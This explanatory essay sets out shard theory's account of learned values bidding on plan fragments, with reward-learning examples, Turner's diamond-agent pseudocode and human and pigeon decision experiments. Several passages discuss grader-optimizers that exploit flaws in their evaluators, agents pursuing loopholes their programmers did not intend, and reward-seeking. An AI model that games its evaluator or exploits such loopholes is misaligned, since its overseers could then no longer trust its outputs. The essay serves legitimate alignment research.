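# Shard theory's account of planning: learned values that bid for and against parts of plans

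## What shard theory is and how it says values are learned

Shard theory is an account of how values form in systems that learn from reward, whether human brains or artificial neural networks. Its central claim is that such a system ends up with many learned influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal that governs everything it does. Each shard is active only in some situations. A child may have one shard that pushes towards juice and another towards playing with an adult, and what the child does depends on which shards are active and how strongly.

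Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They published the theory as essays on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The series, *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), began on 14 July; its other authors were Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The central essay, "The shard theory of human values", followed on 4 September.

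### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes part of its environment, acts, and may then receive a number called the reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the agent's policy as the rule of behaviour it learns in this way. A policy network is a neural network that serves as the policy by turning the agent's observations into probabilities of actions.

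Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. A chess program may make sixty moves before it wins, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them to make more likely next time. Pignatelli and colleagues deal only with credit across time and set aside the question of which parts of the network should receive it. Shard theory has to account for both kinds of credit assignment because, according to the theory, reward strengthens particular computations inside the agent.

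A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the results of an action, and a planner is the part that proposes and assembles sequences of actions. Not all learners are designed to have them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard distinction between model-free methods, which learn good actions directly from experience, and model-based methods, which also learn a model of the environment and use it to plan.

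An agent that maximises expected utility has a utility function, a fixed rule that gives every outcome one number. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, opens with a version of this principle, in which the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

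### The picture that Pope and Turner rejected

Murphy's formula is a fair statement of what an engineer wants from training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that it usually doesn't describe what the trained agent wants, although many people read it that way. Turner proposed a test in which an agent must choose between getting the reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting the reward. An agent that reliably takes the reward is a "reward optimizer", and Turner did not expect training to produce many of them.

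Turner's reason is based on how training works. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts habits of thought into the agent. Suppose a designer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising, grasping and carrying the rubbish. Thoughts about the button played no part, so training did not strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it adds that fact to its world model, but nothing in its training gives it a motive to press the button. Turner added that a robot that firmly valued tidying would have a reason not to press it, since doing so would retrain the robot into one that no longer tidies.

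Training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't mean the agents it produces will seek reward. Natural selection similarly favoured reproductive success without producing people who care above all about spreading their genes. Moreover, if the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for agents that collect reward equally selects for agents that reach the goal and agents that reach red things.

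This shows that the selection argument is not a proof, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking will be rare. Turner conceded that training on a wide range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen reward-directed thinking on every task, while strengthening maze-solving thoughts only in mazes. He also granted that people care about reward to some degree, and guessed that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

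In November 2022 Turner withdrew the essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because this is not always true of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy network directly towards actions that earned more reward. He replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he restricted the essay to model-free methods of this type. The essay can still apply to networks that plan, since a network can develop its own world model during model-free training, but it does not cover systems whose designers build in a search for high-reward plans. Turner thought the main lessons would carry over to other set-ups, and he said he had not yet tried to analyse language models that go through reinforcement learning after their initial training on text.

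Pope and Turner also reject a weaker version of the maximiser picture, in which training instils some other single objective, such as tidiness, and the agent searches for the plan that scores highest on it. In a June 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Pope described values as something like little classifiers, each of which detects a kind of situation and influences what a person thinks or does next, rather than as consistent standards that apply everywhere at once. He also rejected the idea that a person's values amount to maximising some score inside the head. The brain may well contain circuits that rate how things are going, but people do not want surgery that would leave them convinced that everything is fine.

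### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner first developed the theory for humans, based on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex starts out with connections that are locally close to random, so genes give it little specific knowledge or desire. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, constantly predicting its sensory input and improving when those predictions fail. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning, driven by simple, genetically specified reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar.

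Shard theory's worked example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby's movements are clumsy and mostly undirected at first, but eventually it grabs a pouch in plain view and gets it into its mouth. When the baby tastes sugar, its reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just before. The result is little more than a reflex to reach for a pouch in the middle of the visual field, which doesn't help when the pouch is behind the baby.

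Meanwhile, predictive learning has been building a world model in which the pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Suppose the baby turns round while its world model represents a pouch behind it. The baby sees the pouch, its existing reflex leads it to drink the juice, and it gets another reward. Credit assignment can now strengthen a link between the represented pouch and turning. From then on, juice represented in the world model can trigger the behaviour, which previously required a particular pattern of light on the retina.

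Next, the baby's brain begins to plan crudely, running short sequences of actions through the world model before acting on them. If the model predicts that crawling to the table and reaching up will lead to juice, the computations built up by earlier rewards favour that sequence. When the baby carries it out and drinks, the reward strengthens the tendency to favour plans that end in juice. Pope and Turner call all of these computations together, from the reaching reflex to the preference among plans, the juice-shard.

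The juice-shard steers towards juice rather than reward because the baby never had a thought about its own reward circuit for credit assignment to strengthen. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, CHAI's notice on the essay, gives an adult example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that draws the person towards the friend when the friend is nearby.

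The values a learner acquires depend on what it was thinking when the reward arrived. Turner's example is a person eating pizza. If the person was thinking beforehand about friends and a shop round the corner, credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. If the person was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, it strengthens that thought, and the person comes to value reward for its own sake slightly more. The theory therefore allows for reward-seekers, but it predicts that most learners will acquire other values first, because early in learning there is no more reason for a thought about reward to drive behaviour than for a thought about the colour of the wall.

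The juice story is a hypothesis about mechanism, and nobody has observed these steps in an infant's brain. It also relies on the simple version of credit assignment that Turner had to qualify for artificial networks. The assumptions about the brain have drawn objections too. On AXRP, Filan raised twin studies, which find that twins who grow up apart share many preferences. Pope denied that he thinks the newborn mind is a blank slate. He said that genes fix the heartbeat and probably some flinches, and that they incline the eyes towards faces. His default guess for any trait is that genes and environment contribute about half each, but he disputes that genes specify preferences directly. Genes that make sugar more rewarding will tend to produce a person who likes sweets, without any gene specifying a desire for ice cream. Pope admitted that the genetic route is harder to see for religiosity,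 Filan's example, and suggested that genetic differences might affect how rewarding people find a feeling such as awe.

Pope himself raised a case that is harder to explain. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats disliked it and fled. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics the bodily effects of extreme salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer. No past reward could have taught them to do this, since every earlier encounter with the sprayer had been unpleasant. Pope's explanation, which he also credits to the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that the genes specify a predictor for the taste of salt, ordinary learning ties this predictor to the sprayer, and a hard-wired rule makes the predictor's target attractive when the body lacks salt. This explanation is plausible, but it means that something other than reinforcement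 can switch a learned object from repellent to attractive. Pope holds that self-supervised and reinforcement learning make up most of how people learn within a lifetime, and that other factors also contribute.

### Shards, subshards and contexts

A shard is a set of learned computations that similar past events reinforced. It influences decisions when the context activates it. Its components are called subshards, and many of them are simple if-then rules like the one for reaching. The juice rules count as one shard because drinking juice strengthened all of them, although nobody has yet given an exact procedure for saying where one shard stops and another begins. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on shard theory, by Udell and Noosphere89 among others, applies the definition to both biological and artificial networks.

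"Context" here means more than the outside situation. It covers all the internal inputs that reach a circuit at a given moment, which may include hunger, a memory or the current train of thought. When the pouch is behind the baby, nothing in view has changed, but the baby's world model supplies the trigger. On AXRP, Pope described a shard whose trigger and effect are both internal. It becomes active when a person notices that they are thinking rudely, and it pushes their next thought in a politer direction.

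Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. This broad definition covers both a liking for sweets and a commitment to honesty. Filan objected that much of what shapes people's plans, such as habit or ease, is not what anyone means by a value. Pope replied that the influences people call values are mainly distinguished by being endorsed, both by other people and, on reflection, by the person who has them. For example, someone may want to stay a good person for life but not mind if a pill turned them from a better Python programmer into a better JavaScript programmer. On this view, people use the word "value" for the shards they approve of, but all shards work by the same underlying mechanism.

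Shards differ greatly in sophistication. Some are reflexes that fire only when a particular object is in view. Others are active in a wide range of situations and can use the planner and the world model to steer towards a distant result. Pope and Turner say that most shards carry out strategies that worked in the past, using a world model that belongs to the whole agent. They deny that shards are in general full subagents, which would have their own beliefs and their own search for the best plan.

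Learned values can also affect a plan at more than one point. Pope distinguished between the plans that occur to a person and the plans the person prefers after comparing them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks at once of firefighters carrying her out, without first having to consider and reject a plan in which an explosion throws her body clear. Their values have already shaped the list of options before they compare any. Pope declined to say whether the same shards influence both steps, because he saw no evidence favouring either answer.

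When a baby sees a pouch on one side and a laughing adult on the other, at least two shards are active, but the baby can move only one way at a time. Pope and Turner describe a kind of bidding, in which shards push for or against parts of a plan as the planner puts it together. How do many shards produce one plan when none of them is in charge?

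## How shards are said to build a plan by bidding

Pope and Turner expect learning to penalise dithering, since a baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and the adult gets little of either. The planner therefore has to settle on one plan, and the shards influence its choice by bidding. An active juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice by firing in a way that made the baby more likely to carry out such plans in the past. It may also bid against plans that contain no juice.

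A shard's bid is only a habit of influence that past rewards have strengthened. The shard doesn't work out how much to offer, as a bidder at an auction would. Suppose that remembering the taste of juice has often prompted the baby to go and get some. Reward will have strengthened the remembering, so the juice-shard will tend to call up the memory when juice is obtainable. Some other trick might prompt the baby more reliably, but if it has never happened, reward cannot have strengthened it. A full subagent could discover the trick by reasoning about how to get its way, but on Pope and Turner's account most shards could not.

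### From a fragment to a plan

Planning starts from a plan fragment, which shard theorists also call a plan stub. An example is "crawl to the table", which leaves open what the baby will do there. The world model predicts what will follow, such as the juice being within reach, and this prediction can activate further shards. The active shards bid for or against the fragment, and the planner keeps it, changes it or drops it. If the planner keeps the fragment and adds another piece, the world model makes a new prediction, which may activate other shards. For example, no shard may bid against crawling to the table, but adding a reach across a hot cup to get the juice activates any shard formed by an earlier burn.

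In a footnote to their central essay, Pope and Turner say that human planning is more like greedy heuristic search than Monte Carlo tree search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging an unfinished plan. Greedy search repeatedly adds whichever piece looks best by that rule, without reconsidering earlier choices. According to the footnote, shards supply much of the heuristic in people, based on the world model's predictions about the unfinished plan.

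Monte Carlo tree search, which strong Go programs use, takes far more computation per decision. The program builds a tree of possible move sequences. In each round, it follows a promising branch to its end, adds a new move and estimates how good the resulting position is, either by playing random moves until the game finishes or by applying a trained evaluator. It then uses the result to update its estimate for every earlier move on that branch. After thousands of rounds, it plays the first move that has had the best results.

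Someone planning an evening in six steps, with five options at each, could put together 5⁶ = 15,625 complete plans. Greedy search evaluates 5 × 6 = 30 individual options. Tree search need not go through all 15,625 plans either, but it tries many continuations of each opening and can reveal that an attractive first step leads only to poor plans. If people plan greedily, shards mostly bid on fragments of plans. A plan that would have beaten all the others once complete may never be built, because its first step drew too little support.

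Besides raising or lowering a plan's standing, shards can prompt the planner to set subgoals. Later in 2022, Turner described three subshards of a candy-shard. One makes the person grab candy that appears in the centre of the visual field. Another makes the person's mouth water at the word "candy" if hunger is above 20 on a scale Turner made up. The third prompts the planner to set obtaining candy as a subgoal if hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan stub makes candy obtainable.

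Suppose a hungry person is planning to go to the shop for milk. "Go to the shop" meets the last of those conditions, so the planner starts looking for a way to get candy on the same trip. The subshard has only added an item to the agenda. The planner and the world model, which serve the whole agent, fill in the details, so a simple if-then rule can contribute to quite an elaborate plan.

Turner's most detailed account of the process is a story, which he calls speculative, about a schoolboy whose mother has somehow given him two new shards, one for working hard and one for behaving well. At school, his friends start to talk about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that he will still be thinking about the game during his maths class and therefore learn less. The hard-work shard responds to predictions about how much he will learn, and the low prediction triggers a learned habit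 of querying the cause. The world model traces the cause to the conversation, which makes his game-shard more active. That shard pushes for more thoughts about the game, which are rewarding and so lead to more daydreaming.

The new shards bid against the fragment "stay with my friends until class starts" and for planning to begin. The planner takes on the subgoal of removing the cause of the distraction and settles on getting away from the group. The boy asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks off. He doesn't notice the bidding or planning, and feels only some discomfort with the conversation and a wish for an excuse to leave it.

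Nobody has observed such a sequence in a brain, and many other mechanisms could also lead a boy to walk away from his friends. But Turner is committed to the claim that the boy never compares complete plans for the day. He is also committed to the claim that the boy takes his own shards into account when he plans. The boy predicts that his game-shard will take over if he stays, and his currently active shards act on that prediction.

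### Turner's pseudocode

Turner also wrote some pseudocode, an informal program meant for human readers, for an agent that values diamonds. Diamonds are a stock example in alignment research because it is comparatively easy to say what counts as one. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and improves it bit by bit. In condensed form, and with one correction, the program runs:

```
plan  = do nothing
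score = diamond_shard(predicted results of plan)
repeat:
    for each of 5 suggested changes to plan:
        new_plan  = plan with this change
        new_score = diamond_shard(predicted results of new_plan)
        if new_score > score:
            plan, score = new_plan, new_score
    carry out plan; stop if finished
```

The correction is in the line that computes the new score. Turner's printed version builds the modified plan but then predicts the results of the old one. The diamond-shard therefore returns the same score as before, the test for a higher score fails, and the agent never accepts a change and keeps its plan to do nothing. Predicting the results of the modified plan fixes this and matches Turner's description, in which the agent accepts changes that lead to more predicted diamonds. His comments also describe an agent that keeps improving its plan until it can find nothing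 better, but his loop acts after each batch of five suggestions. That slip matters less, since an agent can act on part of a plan and then resume planning.

Carrying out the plan may involve more thinking. Turner notes that the agent might look for nearby diamonds or run a different kind of search, such as research into better ways of making them. He also says that the code leaves a lot out, and that a real shard agent's parts would reason and update at the same time rather than in orderly turns.

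The program does not include bidding. Its agent has a single shard, which returns a number that the program compares with an earlier one. If the agent also had a friendship-shard, the program would need a rule for changes that one shard rates higher and the other lower, and shard theory does not specify one. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* proposes looking for a consistent function from contexts to bids. In its example, an agent has one shard for moving towards cheese and another for moving towards the upper right corner, and the context might be the distance to the cheese. The proposal would fail if no such function predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the function merely listed a move for every situation.

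### Bids against a plan, and vetoes

Pope and Turner write of bidding against plans, and in the school story the new shards bid down a fragment. Turner later used slightly stronger language, writing that a diamond-shard would "reject" plans to trick it. In his pseudocode, however, rejecting a change only means that the change did not raise the predicted number of diamonds. A veto is stronger, because no bid in favour of a plan fragment can outweigh it. Pope and Turner's description of bidding does not include vetoes, so the idea that some shards hold them is an interpretation of the theory. It is a natural one, because people do seem to rule out some options without weighing them, as someone may refuse to consider stealing from a friend, whatever the sum.

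If the planner adds up bids, a bid of +4 outweighs a bid of −3, but no bid can outweigh a veto. An observer can find it hard to tell a veto from a very strong negative bid. A bid of −100 looks like a veto until something attracts a bid of +101, so the observer would have to keep making the option more attractive to see whether the planner ever accepts it. A fragment with a negative bid can still end up in the plan if a good enough continuation makes up for the bid, whereas a veto removes the fragment and every longer plan that would have made it worthwhile.

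This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the planner adds up the bids, which Pope and Turner do not claim. Someone leaving for work can walk past a bakery or take the bus, where a friend will be sitting. If they walk, they can buy cake at the bakery or keep walking.

| Where the bids arise | Option | Sweets | Health | Friendship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Walk past the bakery | +1 | +2 | 0 | 3 |
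| At home | Take the bus | 0 | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| At home, looking ahead | Buy cake | +1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| At home, looking ahead | Walk on | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| In sight of the bakery | Buy cake | +6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| In sight of the bakery | Walk on | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

At home, walking beats the bus by 3 to 2. If the planner looks ahead to the bakery but assumes the bids will stay the same, it expects walking on to beat buying cake by 1 to −2. The person sets off on foot and expects to arrive without cake. When the bakery comes into sight, the context changes and the sweets shard's bid for cake rises from +1 to +6. Cake now beats walking on by 3 to 1, so the person buys it.

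A planner that foresees this change chooses the bus. It predicts that the walk will end in cake, which scores −2 under the bids active at home. The whole walk is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, less than the bus at 2.

This planner uses the bakery bids to predict what the person will do, but the home bids to judge whether that would be good. If it used the bakery bids for both, the cake would count as +3, the walk would come to 6, and the person would set out for the bakery. Turner's account supports using the home bids for that judgement, because only shards that are active now can influence the present plan. His example is a man who is generally kind and considerate but becomes abusive towards his wife whenever they stay in one particular holiday home. Turner expects that, as long as the man is somewhere else and knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the trait.

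Now suppose a health bid of −3 counts as a veto. Buying cake draws that bid, so the planner rejects it however strong the sweets bid becomes. A planner that predicts this expects the person to pass the bakery without buying cake, so it values the walk at 3 + 1 = 4, against 2 for the bus. The person walks and buys nothing. The veto makes it safe to go near the shop, but only if the health-shard is still active in front of the cakes, because an inactive shard can neither bid nor veto.

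### Why values are meant to steer the search

Turner argues that values steer an agent's search and are not what the search tries to maximise. Planning around one's own future weaknesses is a large part of his argument. He writes the agent's policy as a function π: C → A, which assigns an action in the set A to each mental context in the set C. He admits that a fixed set of actions is a simplification, because people also choose what to think about next. In this picture, a value is part of the machinery that computes π. To maximise something, an agent needs a quantity that can be higher or lower, and a rule such as "if candy is in front of you, grab it" does not provide one.

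For this reason Turner calls "maximise my candy-value" a type error, a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. One could measure how fast the output neurons of a person's candy-shard fire and look for whatever makes them fire fastest. Turner expects this would find some strange input that sets off the shard rather than a future with a lot of candy.

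He concedes that most people who talk of maximising their values mean something looser, doing as well as possible by what they care about, and that his complaint is a little pedantic in that case. His pseudocode also weakens the complaint, because the diamond-shard returns a number and the agent looks for changes that raise it. The type error is therefore not enough to support the argument by itself, and more depends on how widely the agent searches and what it is searching for.

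The danger in a wide search is the optimizer's curse. Suppose the agent can see only an estimate of each plan's true value, with an error that averages zero. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. For example, if every plan is worth 0 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.2 among 5 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000.

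If the agent still picked the best plan, it would only be disappointed. But a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* pointed to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which shows that an agent can predictably choose the wrong option if it judges some options much less reliably than others. If the earlier example also included a plan worth 2 that the agent judged without error, at least one of the 100 worthless plans would get a higher estimate and win about nine times in ten. An agent can protect itself by being sceptical of high estimates, but the Bayesian method for doing this requires it to know how reliable its estimates are. Turner quotes a warning that a wide search will also find and exploit large flaws in that knowledge.

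Those errors are random, but an agent that aims for a high estimate has a reason to look for errors. Turner illustrates this with a second version of the schoolboy story, in which the mother makes her son care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, rather than about working hard itself. At first the two boys may behave alike, because studying is an obvious way to get a good evaluation. But the boy who values evaluations does best with whichever plan his mother would rate highest, whatever her reason. If an attractive gym teacher makes her judge a plan too kindly, that error counts in the plan's favour. As the boy becomes cleverer, he can think of more and stranger plans, and his mother would have to judge every one of them correctly. The boy who values hard work gains nothing from her errors, because fooling her doesn't get any work done.

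Turner calls the boy who values evaluations a grader-optimizer, meaning an agent whose main aim is a high output from some evaluator. People can evaluate plans without being grader-optimizers, as when someone thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. An agent can be a grader-optimizer even if it cannot tamper with the evaluator. For example, it might aim for a plan that Albert Einstein would rate highly after long thought, although Einstein is dead. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence.

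Turner argues that values can be quite imperfect if they only steer. Someone would still value candy after losing the subshard that makes the mouth water at the word "candy", even if many other subshards were also lost or their strengths shifted somewhat. Similarly, two students will probably both do well at school even if one is drawn slightly more to good grades and the other to learning. Changing the concept itself would matter, though. If every mention of candy in the shard became a mention of flowers, the person would presumably start eating flowers when hungry.

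One commenter doubted that behaviour changes so smoothly, and worried that strengthening a candy-shard might suddenly make killing everyone for their candy an attractive plan. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes would occur and called them a key source of danger. Competing bids can easily produce them. In the bakery example, raising the sweets bid for cake from +1 to +3.9 changes nothing, but above +4 the person buys cake. Turner replied that many other changes make no such difference, and that he wanted to understand which ones do.

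Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the distinction between steering and maximising. The loop in Turner's pseudocode seemed to serve only to find changes that the diamond-shard scores highly, which looked to Shah like ordinary goal-directed planning, so he asked why that agent was not a grader-optimizer. Turner compared the loop to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes a small adjustment that reduces the network's error. Gradient descent is very different from choosing at random among all the networks with the lowest possible error, and Turner held that improving a plan in small steps likewise differs from finding the plan with the highest possible score. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer and was relying on examples.

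In the same exchange, Turner put more weight on where an agent's ideas come from. Values also shape which plans occur to an agent, as in Pope's example of the burning building, and Turner traced this to past rewards. An agent that earned its rewards by getting diamonds will tend to think up plans about diamonds, while one that earned them by getting high scores from a diamond-evaluator will tend to think up plans about the evaluator, such as studying how it works.

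Shah did not dispute this, but he pointed out that the argument now depended on the agent's history of rewards, which Turner's comparison of the two designs had left out. Training might just as well produce a boy who values challenges that require hard work, and who keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. Another commenter added that if the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent may come up with a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the programmer considers a loophole. Turner has removed the conflict between the agent and its own evaluator, but the agent could still be in conflict with its makers.

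These objections seem right, but they are compatible with much of what Turner says. The bidding picture explains how an agent could act on a value without exploiting its flaws. It does not show that training will produce the intended value. Turner guessed that instilling such a value would be moderately hard or hard, and thought that getting good results from a grader-optimizer would be much harder.

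In an imagined conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Turner raises the worry that the curse will return as the agent becomes more capable. Getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which makes the curse worse. Turner replies that thinking about something is also a decision, and active shards steer it like any other. An agent that values diamonds can predict that if it went through every conceivable plan, including plans designed to deceive it, it would end up deceived and with fewer diamonds. It therefore spends its time on better methods of making diamonds. For the same reason, it would not want to become smarter in a way that made it delude itself.

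Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, had suggested a different explanation of why an agent would distrust its own judgement. The agent might be loyal to an ideal utility function that its everyday evaluations only approximate, and it would then avoid any search that exploits the gap between them. Turner thinks people need no such ideal. In his view, the shards that push someone towards food or friends also push against ways of thinking that would lead to less food or fewer friends, and nothing more fundamental makes the person care about these things.

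Turner's reply holds only as far as the agent can tell in advance which lines of thought are dangerous. A correspondent described a case where the hard-working schoolboy reads some popular neuroscience, decides brain surgery would cure his distractions, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed this could happen. He claims only that the boy, because he isn't looking for mistakes, will make ordinary ones rather than the worst possible ones. The arithmetic of the curse partly supports this. With random, normally distributed errors, going from 100 plans to a million raises the highest estimate only from about 2.5 to about 4.9. But this result assumes the errors are this mild, and a plan that happens to be very persuasive for bad reasons may not fit that assumption.

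In an agent with several shards, the plans that one shard bids for can also mislead another. In Turner's example, a shard for luxury goods bids for buying a golden laptop. The plan comes with the thought that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people, which wins the altruism-shard's support. Turner identifies this with motivated reasoning. Bidding could easily produce it, since reward strengthens ways of presenting a plan that have got similar plans adopted before. He expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach a settlement.

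## What the account predicts about inconsistent behaviour

If different shards are active in different situations, a person's choices should sometimes conflict. Pope and Turner's central essay uses this idea to explain several familiar human inconsistencies. In each case, the competing account treats the person as an agent with a fixed utility function, and choices are incoherent if no single such function could produce them. Psychologists and economists had described all of these inconsistencies long before 2022, so explaining them is weaker evidence for shard theory than predicting a new one would be.

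### Temptation, money and snacks

Some shoppers stay out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. Pope and Turner argue that this makes no sense for an agent that maximises a fixed function of sweets, health and leisure. Such an agent would buy the sweets if it wanted them and walk past if it didn't, so a detour would only waste time. On their account, shards that can plan ahead keep the person away from the sight of sweets, much as the planner in the bakery example took the bus.

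This is an explanation after the fact, and an economist could keep the fixed utility function by counting the discomfort of resisting as negative utility. As a test, a shop could hide the sweets behind a plain shutter but sell them as readily as before. Shard theory suggests that fewer people would then avoid the aisle. A theory based on discomfort could also explain that result, but wouldn't have to predict it.

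Pope and Turner's next case is that many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365 days. The standard economic model, exponential discounting, multiplies the value of money by the same factor d for every day of delay. Under this model, a person takes the $500 today if 500 is greater than 505d. For the later pair, they compare 500d³⁶⁵ with 505d³⁶⁶, and dividing both by d³⁶⁵ gives the same comparison. The model therefore cannot produce both choices. Taking the $500 today also requires d to be below about 0.990, which would make a dollar a year from now worth less than three cents.

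Pope and Turner attribute the switch to the person's history of rewards. Money available today activates shards that formed around immediate gratification, and these shards respond much less to money a year away. But hyperbolic discounting can produce the same switch without shards. It values an amount A after a delay of D days at A/(1 + kD). If k is 0.02, $505 tomorrow is worth about $495 today, so the person takes $500 today instead. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $505 is worth $60.70 and the $500 is worth $60.24, so the person waits the extra day. In *Sunk Cost* (2012), a study of pigeons, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe cite evidence that animals also discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. The formula describes behaviour but not its cause, so shards might still produce the curve.

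Making both choices on the same day is not incoherent, because a utility function can assign any number to each combination of amount and date. But the person can lose money if their preference changes as the date approaches. Suppose someone with k = 0.02 holds a promise of $500 in 365 days. For a fee of 25 cents, a trader replaces it with $505 in 366 days. A year later, the trader offers $500 immediately for the $505 due the next day, and charges $4 for the swap. The person accepts both times and ends up with the original $500 on the original date, less $4.25 in fees. Someone who foresaw the second swap would refuse the first, much as the shopper avoids the aisle.

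Hunger has a similar effect on choices about the future. People choosing a snack for a later date are more likely to pick a chocolate bar if they are hungry now, and fruit if they have just eaten. With a fixed utility function, present hunger should matter only if it helps to predict hunger on the later date. Psychologists usually attribute the effect to projection bias, in which people wrongly project their present tastes onto the future. Pope and Turner instead argue that many adults know they will want the chocolate later, but while they are full, their craving shards are inactive and their more deliberative shards determine the choice.

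This comes closest to a real prediction, because an experiment could distinguish the two explanations. The experimenter could ask people to forecast their later cravings, pay them for accuracy, and have them choose a snack. If present hunger still affected the choice when the forecasts were accurate, misprediction could not fully explain the effect. If the effect disappeared when the forecasts improved, Pope and Turner's explanation would be wrong.

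Framing effects are less informative. A patient with a fixed utility function over outcomes should make the same decision about an operation whether the surgeon describes it as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. Pope and Turner argue that the wording is part of the context, and different wordings activate different shards. They add that people hesitate to drink from a cup labelled "poison" even if they attached the label themselves.

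Many other theories also allow for inconsistent behaviour. One reader pointed to the economist Douglas Bernheim, who suggests that people often decide how to weigh the different sides of their experience only when they have to choose, and that the weights may depend on context. Turner accepted part of the comparison and agreed that shard theory could be seen as a hypothesis about where such context-sensitive preferences come from. To predict a framing effect, though, a shard theorist would have to say beforehand which words will activate which shards. When another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner replied that experiments are difficult because a person's present shards depend sensitively on their past rewards. He thought it would be easier to refute the theory through its assumptions about the brain.

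### Sunk costs and the pigeon experiment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a paper on what pigeons and people have in common, explains that under economic theory a decision to invest further should depend only on future prospects. People often break this rule. In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) describe a 1990 experiment by Garland, who asked people to imagine working for a company that was developing a military aircraft and had just learned that a competitor would probably reach the market first. Most chose to keep investing, and they were more likely to do so when the company had already spent more.

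Pope and Turner suggest two reasons why people tend to continue what they are doing. During an activity, the active shards are mostly the ones that bid for it, so it gets more support than it would at other times. Concrete situations also activate shards more strongly than imagined ones, which favours the current activity over an imagined alternative. While writing the essay, Pope and Turner found and reported a result that seemed to count against this explanation, the fourth experiment in *Sunk Cost*.

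Pattison and colleagues gave each pigeon a green key on the left, which produced grain after 30 pecks, and a red key on the right, which produced grain after 10. On many trials, the bird first had to peck the green key 10, 15 or 20 times. The key then went dark, and the bird pecked a white key in the centre, so that returning to green and switching to red would take equal effort. Both coloured keys then lit up, and the bird could either finish its 30 pecks on green or make 10 on red.

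Four pigeons usually returned to a green key they had started pecking, even though switching to a red key never took more pecks. After 10 pecks, when green needed 20 more, they returned to it 76.5 per cent of the time. They returned 87.8 per cent of the time after 15 pecks and 95.8 per cent after 20, when either key needed 10 more. All four preferred red when they had not already pecked at green.

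For another four pigeons, the experimenters made the number of pecks remaining independent of the number already made. Green now needed 10, 15, 20 or 30 more pecks, chosen at random. These birds strongly preferred red after every amount of earlier pecking.

All eight birds had been pecking at green just before they chose. If people and pigeons persist because the shards for the current activity are already active, both groups should have persisted. The clearest comparison is after 10 pecks, when finishing on green took 20 more pecks in the first group and, if the four random numbers were equally common, an average of 18.75 more in the second. The two groups made opposite choices despite this small difference.

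A shard theorist can reply that the two groups had different histories of reward. Each peck at green had reliably brought food closer for the first group but not for the second. Consistent with this, Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) found in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* that pigeons showed the sunk cost effect only if their training had included trials on which working at the more demanding option led to food. Pope and Turner acknowledged that they might have misapplied their theory to the experiment. The reply is reasonable, but it abandons the explanation they had given, and a theory that can appeal either to present activation or to past reward needs to specify which will determine behaviour. The experiment was also small, with only four birds in the persistent group, and their preference for green after 10 pecks was not statistically significant.

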